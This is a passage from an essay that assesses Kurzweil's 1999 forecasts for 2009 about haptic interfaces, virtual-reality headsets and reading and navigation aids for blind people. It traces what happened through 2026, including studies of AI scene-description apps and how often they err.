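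Whether games "widely used" force feedback depends on whether vibration counts. If it does, the prediction is true, but it was already close to true when Kurzweil made it. Nintendo and Sony had brought out vibrating controllers in 1997, and by the end of 2009 the three leading consoles had sold well over 100 million units, nearly all with controllers that could vibrate. Devices that pushed back against the player were mostly steering wheels and joysticks for enthusiasts, and the Falcon never became a standard controller. Kurzweil's claim about training is better supported, because flight simulators had for decades used motors to reproduce the forces on a pilot's controls.

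### Surgeons in training and patients at a distance

Surgical simulators were useful by 2009, whether or not they simulated touch. Seymour and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 surgical residents at Yale to ordinary training, either alone or with added practice on MIST-VR, a simulator without force feedback. Each resident then dissected a gallbladder from a patient's liver under supervision, and surgeons who didn't know who had used the simulator scored videos of the operations. The simulator group worked 29 percent faster and averaged 1.2 errors, compared with 7.4 in the other group.

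Cohen and colleagues (2006) tested a simulator with force feedback. They randomly assigned 45 trainee gastroenterologists from 16 hospitals to ten hours on a colonoscopy simulator or to no simulator training, then graded their first 200 real procedures. The simulator group was more competent over the first 100 cases, but both groups needed a median of 160 cases to reach 90 percent competence. Neither trial isolates the effect of touch, since each compared a simulator with no simulator. Still, the Yale result shows that a simulator without a haptic interface could be valuable.

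The evidence that such training was routine is much weaker. Korndorffer and colleagues published a survey of American general surgery programmes in 2006. Of the 162 programmes that replied, 55 percent had a laboratory for practising keyhole surgery. Many laboratories relied on box trainers, in which the trainee uses real instruments on pegs, gauze and thread. From the 2009–10 academic year, the American Board of Surgery required graduates to pass a test that used a box trainer. Box trainers give a realistic sense of touch without motors, so they reduced the need for the technology Kurzweil had predicted.

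Kurzweil cited several simulators but gave no figure for how many doctors trained on them. He cited a survey in which 55 percent of respondents used "virtual patients", but he used it to support a separate prediction about simulated patients.

Kurzweil's evidence for telemedicine includes no examination by touch. The Cisco and Polycom systems he described carried video, sound and medical data. He also mentioned remote surgery, but sending a surgeon's hand movements to a robot doesn't allow examination by touch unless the robot sends sensation back. The da Vinci surgical robot, which he called the leader in its field, had no force feedback until its maker, Intuitive Surgical, introduced a new model in 2024. Elsewhere in the review he listed a University at Buffalo experiment in sending touch over the internet, which would have been relevant here.

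Even telemedicine by video was slow to become common. *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* (Kling, 2017) described it as "just starting to penetrate the health care industry". In 2020, during the pandemic, telehealth visits under Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, rose from under a million a year to more than 50 million. The video technology had hardly changed, but patients suddenly needed it and the government relaxed its payment rules.

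### Credit for predicting a limit

In three of the seven predictions about touch in his tally, Kurzweil expected the technology to fall short. He wrote that there would be no satisfactory touch environment, that its absence would keep virtual sex out of the mainstream, and that touch in virtual reality would still be limited. He marked each one "correct", although all three follow from the same shortcoming.

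Correctly predicting a limit deserves some credit because the prediction could have been wrong. Anyone who believed this one would have avoided investing in full-body suits that were not going to work by 2009. But most things that don't exist in a given year still don't exist ten years later, so a forecaster can easily make many correct predictions this way. The difficulty was also well known. In a 1999 survey, whose summary reappeared online as Brooks (2012), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote that virtual reality now "barely works" and listed satisfactory haptics among the unsolved problems. Removing the three predictions hardly changes Kurzweil's overall score, which stays at 86 percent, but including them makes his record on touch look better than it is.

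Kurzweil predicted that the limit would end by 2019, and he missed that date by a wide margin. The forum post *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes his chapter on that year, which describes a touch environment that matches or exceeds the resolution of human skin and reproduces pressure, temperature, texture and moistness. The book's timeline for 2019, reproduced in *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), predicts that people will use this environment to do "virtually anything with anybody" at any distance.

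Nothing on sale in 2026 comes close to this. Vests for gamers cost a few hundred dollars and contain a few dozen vibration motors. The HaptX G1, one of the most advanced gloves, presses on the skin with about 130 small air-driven bubbles per hand, and brakes on its cables stop the fingers from closing through a virtual object. It costs several thousand dollars and needs a separate air supply. A fingertip can distinguish points about 2 millimetres apart, so matching that resolution would take about 25 bubbles per square centimetre. The glove is attached only to the hand, so the wearer can grip a virtual cup but can still push an arm through a virtual table.

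### Headsets from the Oculus Rift to 2026

Consumer virtual reality revived in 2012, when Palmer Luckey's company Oculus raised $2.4 million on Kickstarter for a headset called the Rift. Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion. The consumer Rift went on sale in March 2016, seven years after Kurzweil's date, with a view of roughly 90 degrees and a sensor that tracked head movement. It needed a powerful computer, but it surrounded the player with sights and sounds.

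| Headset | On sale by | Launch price | Pixels per eye | Tracks leaning and walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuzix VR920 | 2008 | $399 | 640 × 480 | No |
| Oculus Rift | 2016 | $599 | 1,080 × 1,200 | Yes |
| Meta Quest 2 | 2020 | $299 | 1,832 × 1,920 | Yes |
| Apple Vision Pro | 2024 | $3,499 | About 3,660 × 3,200 | Yes |

The Quest 2 removed the need for a computer. It had a phone-type processor, and course slides from Stanford (2026) show that it had four cameras and a screen that could refresh up to 120 times a second. Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets of all models by early 2023. That is a real market, but a small one by the standards of gaming. Sony's PlayStation 5 came out a month after the Quest 2, cost more, and had sold over 80 million by late 2025. Only about 2 percent of people who play on Steam, the PC games service, have a headset connected.

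The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual meeting place, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, short of its original target of 500,000. Apple did no better with far superior hardware. The research firm IDC estimated that it shipped about 390,000 Vision Pros in 2024, a low number surely due in large part to the price.

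Meta can't have failed for lack of money, since its Reality Labs division, which also develops smart glasses, lost more than $80 billion from 2020 to 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff, closed three studios that made virtual reality games and moved investment towards glasses. Meta, the largest maker of headsets, also announced the end of Workrooms, its main app for holding work meetings in virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected people to meet in virtual environments by 2009.

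Until about 2016, virtual reality fell short of Kurzweil's predictions because good enough screens and sensors were not yet affordable. Delayed technology is a poor explanation for the decade since. A $299 headset met his description of games in 2020, but most players still chose a television, a computer or a phone. Current headsets are heavy and make some people ill, so part of the weak demand may still be due to delayed technology, and better headsets might increase it.

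People do like virtual worlds, however. Roblox, an online service where players build games and meet in them, averaged more than 150 million users a day in the third quarter of 2025. Many were children, and most used ordinary screens. Its blocky characters are about as far from "full visual realism" as Second Life's were. Kurzweil was right that many people would socialise in virtual places, but he overestimated how much they would care about realism or feeling surrounded by the virtual world.

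Touch is different because consumers have never had the chance to reject what Kurzweil described. Nobody sells an affordable device that can stop a person's arm at a virtual table, so sales don't yet measure how many people would want one.

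## Reading machines and navigation aids for blind people

Kurzweil had worked on reading machines for about 25 years when he wrote the 2009 chapter, so he knew this field far better than headsets or touch devices. He predicted that print-to-speech reading machines for blind people would be "very small, inexpensive, palm-sized devices" that could read books, other documents, signs and displays, and could read electronic documents equally well. He also expected useful GPS navigation devices to help blind people find their way and avoid obstacles. Users would control these devices through two-way voice communication, as if they had a guide dog that could read and talk.

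In 2010 Kurzweil graded all of these claims correct, citing mainly a phone-based reader from his own company. That evidence supports the claims about reading much better than those about obstacles and conversation.

Kurzweil had made a similar forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), which described pocket-sized machines that would read signs as well as pages, describe pictures and translate. The book added that most blind and dyslexic people would have one. His review quotes the forecast but stops just before this prediction of common use.

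Two years later, Kurzweil (1992) gave firmer dates in a magazine column, *The End of Handicaps, Part 1*. He expected that by the end of the 1990s reading machines would cost less than $1,000 and small handheld cameras would replace page scanners. The first handheld reader went on sale in 2006. His 1999 prediction for 2009 therefore moved back the date of something he had originally expected by about 2000.

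### From a washing machine to a phone

Kurzweil introduced the Kurzweil Reading Machine in January 1976. It was about the size of a small washing machine and cost $50,000, according to *Reading by Hand*, a product review from the American Foundation for the Blind. The National Federation of the Blind bought five early machines and placed them around the United States for blind people to test. By 1992 reading machines weighed less than 20 pounds and cost $5,000 to $12,000.

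The NFB and Kurzweil then developed the K-NFB Reader, which combined a digital camera and a pocket computer in one case. About 500 NFB members tested it before its release in July 2006. A version for the four-ounce Nokia N82 phone followed in early 2008.

| Reading machine | Year of price | Price | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil Reading Machine | 1976 | $50,000 | Large stand-alone unit |
| K-NFB Reader | 2006 | $3,495 | Camera and pocket computer, 15 ounces |
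| knfbReader Mobile | 2008 | About $2,100 | Software and Nokia phone |
| knfbReader Mobile | Mid-2009 | $1,370 | Software and Nokia phone |
| KNFB Reader app | 2014 | $99.99 | Software for the iPhone |
| Microsoft's Seeing AI | 2017 | Free | Software for the iPhone |

*Join the Club* (Hingson, 2009) gives the 2009 price, which rose to $1,665 with a screen reader, the program that speaks a phone's menus and messages. That was more than two weeks' pay for a typical full-time American worker. It was cheap compared with other equipment for blind people, such as a pocket computer with a braille display, which cost about $5,000. But AFB's review of the phone version, *A Picture Becomes a Thousand Words*, called it "certainly expensive", and it still cost more than the $1,000 Kurzweil had forecast for the 1990s. I don't think "inexpensive" was true in 2009.

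Few people owned one. Hingson, who ran the NFB's sales of the device, wrote in *A knfbReader for Christmas?* (2009) that it had become part of the lives of "thousands of blind people throughout the world". Even ten thousand users, all of them American, would have been less than 1 percent of the 1.3 million legally blind people in the United States.

### From a photograph to a voice

A reading machine has to photograph the page, find the text, recognise the letters, put the words in order and speak them. A mistake at one stage usually spoils the stages after it.

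The user has to get the whole page into the picture without seeing it. AFB reported in 2004 that earlier handheld scanners had failed because blind users couldn't move them straight across a page. A camera captures the page all at once, but AFB's testers still found aiming the hardest skill to learn. The 2006 reader could take a trial picture and announce which edges of the page were visible and how much of the frame the page filled.

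Small print can be recognized only if the picture has enough pixels. The Nokia's camera took pictures 2,592 pixels long. If an 11-inch page fills 85 percent of that length, each inch gets about 200 pixels, and a lower-case letter in 10-point type is about 13 pixels high. On a newspaper page twice as long, the same letter would be only 6 or 7 pixels high, too few for reliable recognition.

The software then separates the letters from the background, which is easiest with dark ink on white paper. High-school students who tested the 2006 reader for AFB gave it 5 out of 5 for plain black text but 2 for white print on dark blue. The phone version produced nothing intelligible from newspaper articles until the reviewer put a black cloth under the page. Curved surfaces distort the letters, so AFB's testers sometimes had to cut the label off a can.

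Next, the software compares each shape with known letters and uses likely words to settle doubtful cases. Suppose it gets 99 percent of characters right and its errors are independent. A page of 2,000 characters then contains about 20 mistakes, which a listener can often correct from context. But a ten-digit phone number is entirely right only about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10), and a wrong digit sounds as plausible as the right one.

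Columns and tables cause problems even when the software recognizes every letter correctly. If it reads straight across two newspaper columns, it mixes two sentences together. The phone therefore had one setting for books and articles and another for bills and memos.

Finally, a speech synthesiser expands abbreviations, works out the pronunciation and generates the sound. It can mispronounce names or read "St." as "saint" where the text means "street". Kurzweil separately predicted that synthetic voices would sound fully human by 2009, and he marked this only partially correct because they were still recognisably synthetic in long passages.

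The phone version worked well on many everyday documents. AFB's reviewer used it to check out of a hotel without help and to tell regular coffee from decaffeinated. Barber (2008) reported in *The KnfbReader Mobile* that it took about 15 seconds to process a page, but found it too slow for sorting banknotes at a supermarket checkout.

Signs and displays were harder for the machines to read. The 2006 reader scored 2.5 out of 5 on a large lobby sign and often struggled with letters above 48 points. One user of the phone version read menus posted on a wall with it, and Kurzweil wrote in his review that it could read cash machine displays. But the manual for the later iPhone app, reproduced by VIP Conduit, still warned of lower accuracy on very large print and on LED and LCD screens.

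The claim about electronic documents was more accurate. The phone could read text files aloud, and with a screen reader its owner could also use email and the web. This made it a good portable reader for documents whose publishers had left the text accessible.

### Routes, obstacles and conversation

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time radio signals take to arrive from satellites. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Radio waves travel 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so even small timing errors affect the calculated position. A phone is typically accurate to about 5 metres under open sky and less accurate among tall buildings that reflect the signals.

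A phone's GPS is accurate enough for "turn left at the next street", but a pavement may be only 2 metres wide, so the phone can't reliably show which side of the kerb its owner is on. Better accuracy wouldn't help with obstacles, because GPS only locates the receiver. Everything else has to come from a map, which won't show a low branch or a bicycle left on the pavement that morning.

Kurzweil was right about GPS routes. Talking GPS devices for blind people were on sale by 2009, including the Trekker, which he cited. They benefited considerably from the US government's decision in May 2000 to stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals, as well as from faster chips. The degradation had limited accuracy to about 100 metres. In his review, Kurzweil also credits his company's reader with GPS navigation, but AFB's account shows that this was a feature of the phone, and blind users needed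 a separate screen reader to operate it.

His evidence on obstacles is much weaker. The review says that devices for both functions "have been introduced", but it describes its two examples for obstacles, an optical radar and a wearable warning system, as still in development. Neither can support a grade of "correct" for 2009.

The UltraCane, which was already on sale, was better evidence. It sent out ultrasound and vibrated in the user's hand when an echo came back, so it could warn of objects at head height that an ordinary cane would miss. But companies had sold electronic obstacle detectors since the 1970s, and most blind people still relied on a cane or a guide dog. Kurzweil had acknowledged in 1992 that such devices "have not yet proved useful". The UltraCane might satisfy the prediction if such devices only had to exist, but it used no GPS and hardly shows that they had become useful.

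The printed book predicts "two-way voice communication", but the review quotes the prediction without "two-way". Under the book's wording, a phone that reads text aloud isn't enough, because the user must also be able to speak to it. AFB and Barber both describe operating the reader by pressing keys. Kurzweil says it could be driven by voice commands, but the link he gives for this is to the Nokia's general manual. He also cites the iPhone's voice control, which made calls and played music, and tracking devices with "two-way voice communications", which presumably connected the wearer to another person. None of these was a talking navigation aid for blind people.

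### When the forecaster builds the product

In October 2001 Kurzweil and Marc Maurer, then the NFB's president, proposed dates for a handheld reading machine. Maurer had predicted 2006. Kurzweil had said 2004 on the morning of his speech, published as *Remarks at The Celebration* (2001), but in the speech he suggested that they "shoot for 2005", which sounds more like a target than a forecast. Hingson writes that Kurzweil and the NFB's leaders together decided to produce the machine by 2006, and they did.

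In a 2012 paper on predictions about AI, Armstrong and Sotala describe a plan as a conditional prediction that it will succeed if someone decides to carry it out. The reading machine fits this description well. Its success shows that Kurzweil could judge what was feasible, but it is weaker evidence that he could foresee what other people would choose to build, because he chose to build the machine himself.

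Still, Kurzweil couldn't release the product whenever he chose. He told Speech Technology, in *New Phone Reads to the Blind*, that phones with enough processing power and a good enough camera had become available only recently. Kendrick (2008), in *A Reading Machine In Your Pocket*, reports that in 2002 Kurzweil had predicted a pocket-sized reader within six years. He announced it in January 2008. He deserves credit for predicting the date, because it depended on phone makers he didn't control.

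Intel also had a product on the market by 2009, a camera-based reader released that November. Pneuma Solutions' *What I Think About Intel Reader* describes it as about the size of a paperback and weighing a pound. It cost about $1,500 and was too big for most palms, but its release suggests that something close to Kurzweil's prediction would have come true without him. A 2008 blog post, *offers potential for free, portable OCR*, describes a cheaper experiment, a service that recognised text in photographs sent from ordinary phones and emailed back a document.

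Kurzweil timed the invention well, but his timing looks less impressive by Armstrong's test of whether someone who believed the prediction could have profited from it. Nokia stopped making the N82 in mid-2009, and some blind people kept carrying an old Nokia alongside their new phone just to use the reader, according to AFB's *KNFB Reader for iOS*. The iPhone version arrived only in September 2014. Maurer (2015) writes in *The KNFB Reader Becomes the Property of the Nation’s Blind* that the company wasn't earning enough to continue, and the NFB took over the reader in April 2015.

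### AI descriptions and camera glasses

Reading machines became cheap once they were software for phones that people already owned. The iPhone app cost $99.99, about a thirty-fifth of the price of the 2006 reader, but some blind users thought this was too much. One commenter on AppleVis' *KNFBReader iOS App Announced for $99* (2014) was already getting good results from a cheaper app. Microsoft released Seeing AI for free in 2017. Kurzweil's prediction that reading machines would be inexpensive by 2009 therefore came true five to eight years late.

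Kurzweil also expected reading machines to become "seeing machines" early in this century, able to describe a scene to the user and answer questions about it. Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, introduced a similar feature in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs and answer follow-up questions.

These descriptions are useful but often wrong. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use such an app for two weeks and keep a diary. On average, they rated it 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. The app answered 22.2 percent of their follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8 percent. In a 2024 diary study by some of the same researchers, satisfaction with an older description app averaged 2.76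 out of 5.

High trust combined with frequent errors is worrying. An old reading machine that misread a label often produced gibberish, so the listener knew to try again. A language model can give a wrong answer in a sensible sentence, and a blind user may have no way to check it. Some participants in the 2026 study trusted the app with questions about medicine doses, according to an early report on the study's diaries.

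Describing live video is even harder. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat*, Chang and colleagues (2025) observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT's video mode. It could answer questions about still scenes, but it did not give the continuous descriptions they needed when things moved, and it misjudged distances and directions. Participants used it to supplement their usual ways of getting around. Both studies were small, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but one mistake about a kerb or a car can be fatal.

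Camera glasses don't replace a cane, but they help people who have only one hand free because they are holding a cane or a guide dog's harness. Wearers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses can question the AI model or call a Be My Eyes volunteer who sees through the camera. In *The Future of Intelligent Technology and Its Impact on Disabilities*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2010 people would wear tiny readers on their lapels that scanned in all directions. Their camera faces only forward, but the glasses allow the two-way conversation that was missing in 2009.

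### "Mere inconveniences"

Kurzweil also predicted that disabled people would "routinely" describe their disabilities as mere inconveniences, and that intelligent technology would be "the great leveler". He marked this correct too. His evidence on blindness was a Wall Street manager who called it a "minor, minor impairment" and David Paterson, a legally blind man who became governor of New York. Kurzweil says people treated this as routine, but in December 2008 the NFB protested when the television show *Saturday Night Live* made fun of Paterson's blindness. Two successful people are also too small a sample to show what disabled people routinely say.

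The NFB had long held a view close to Kurzweil's, but for a different reason. Its leaders taught that proper training and opportunity could reduce blindness to a physical nuisance. They thought the larger problem was other people's low expectations, which a better reading machine wouldn't necessarily change. The NFB didn't think that problem was solved by 2009. In a report that year, which Freedom Scientific later cited, it said that over 70 percent of blind adults were unemployed and that fewer than 10 percent of legally blind Americans read braille. The employment figure probably includes people who weren't looking for work, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology had become a great leveler.

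New technology could also create barriers. In June 2009 the National Federation of the Blind and the American Council of the Blind sued Arizona State University over its plan to give students textbooks on Amazon's Kindle DX. The device could read books aloud, but blind students couldn't use its menus to choose one.
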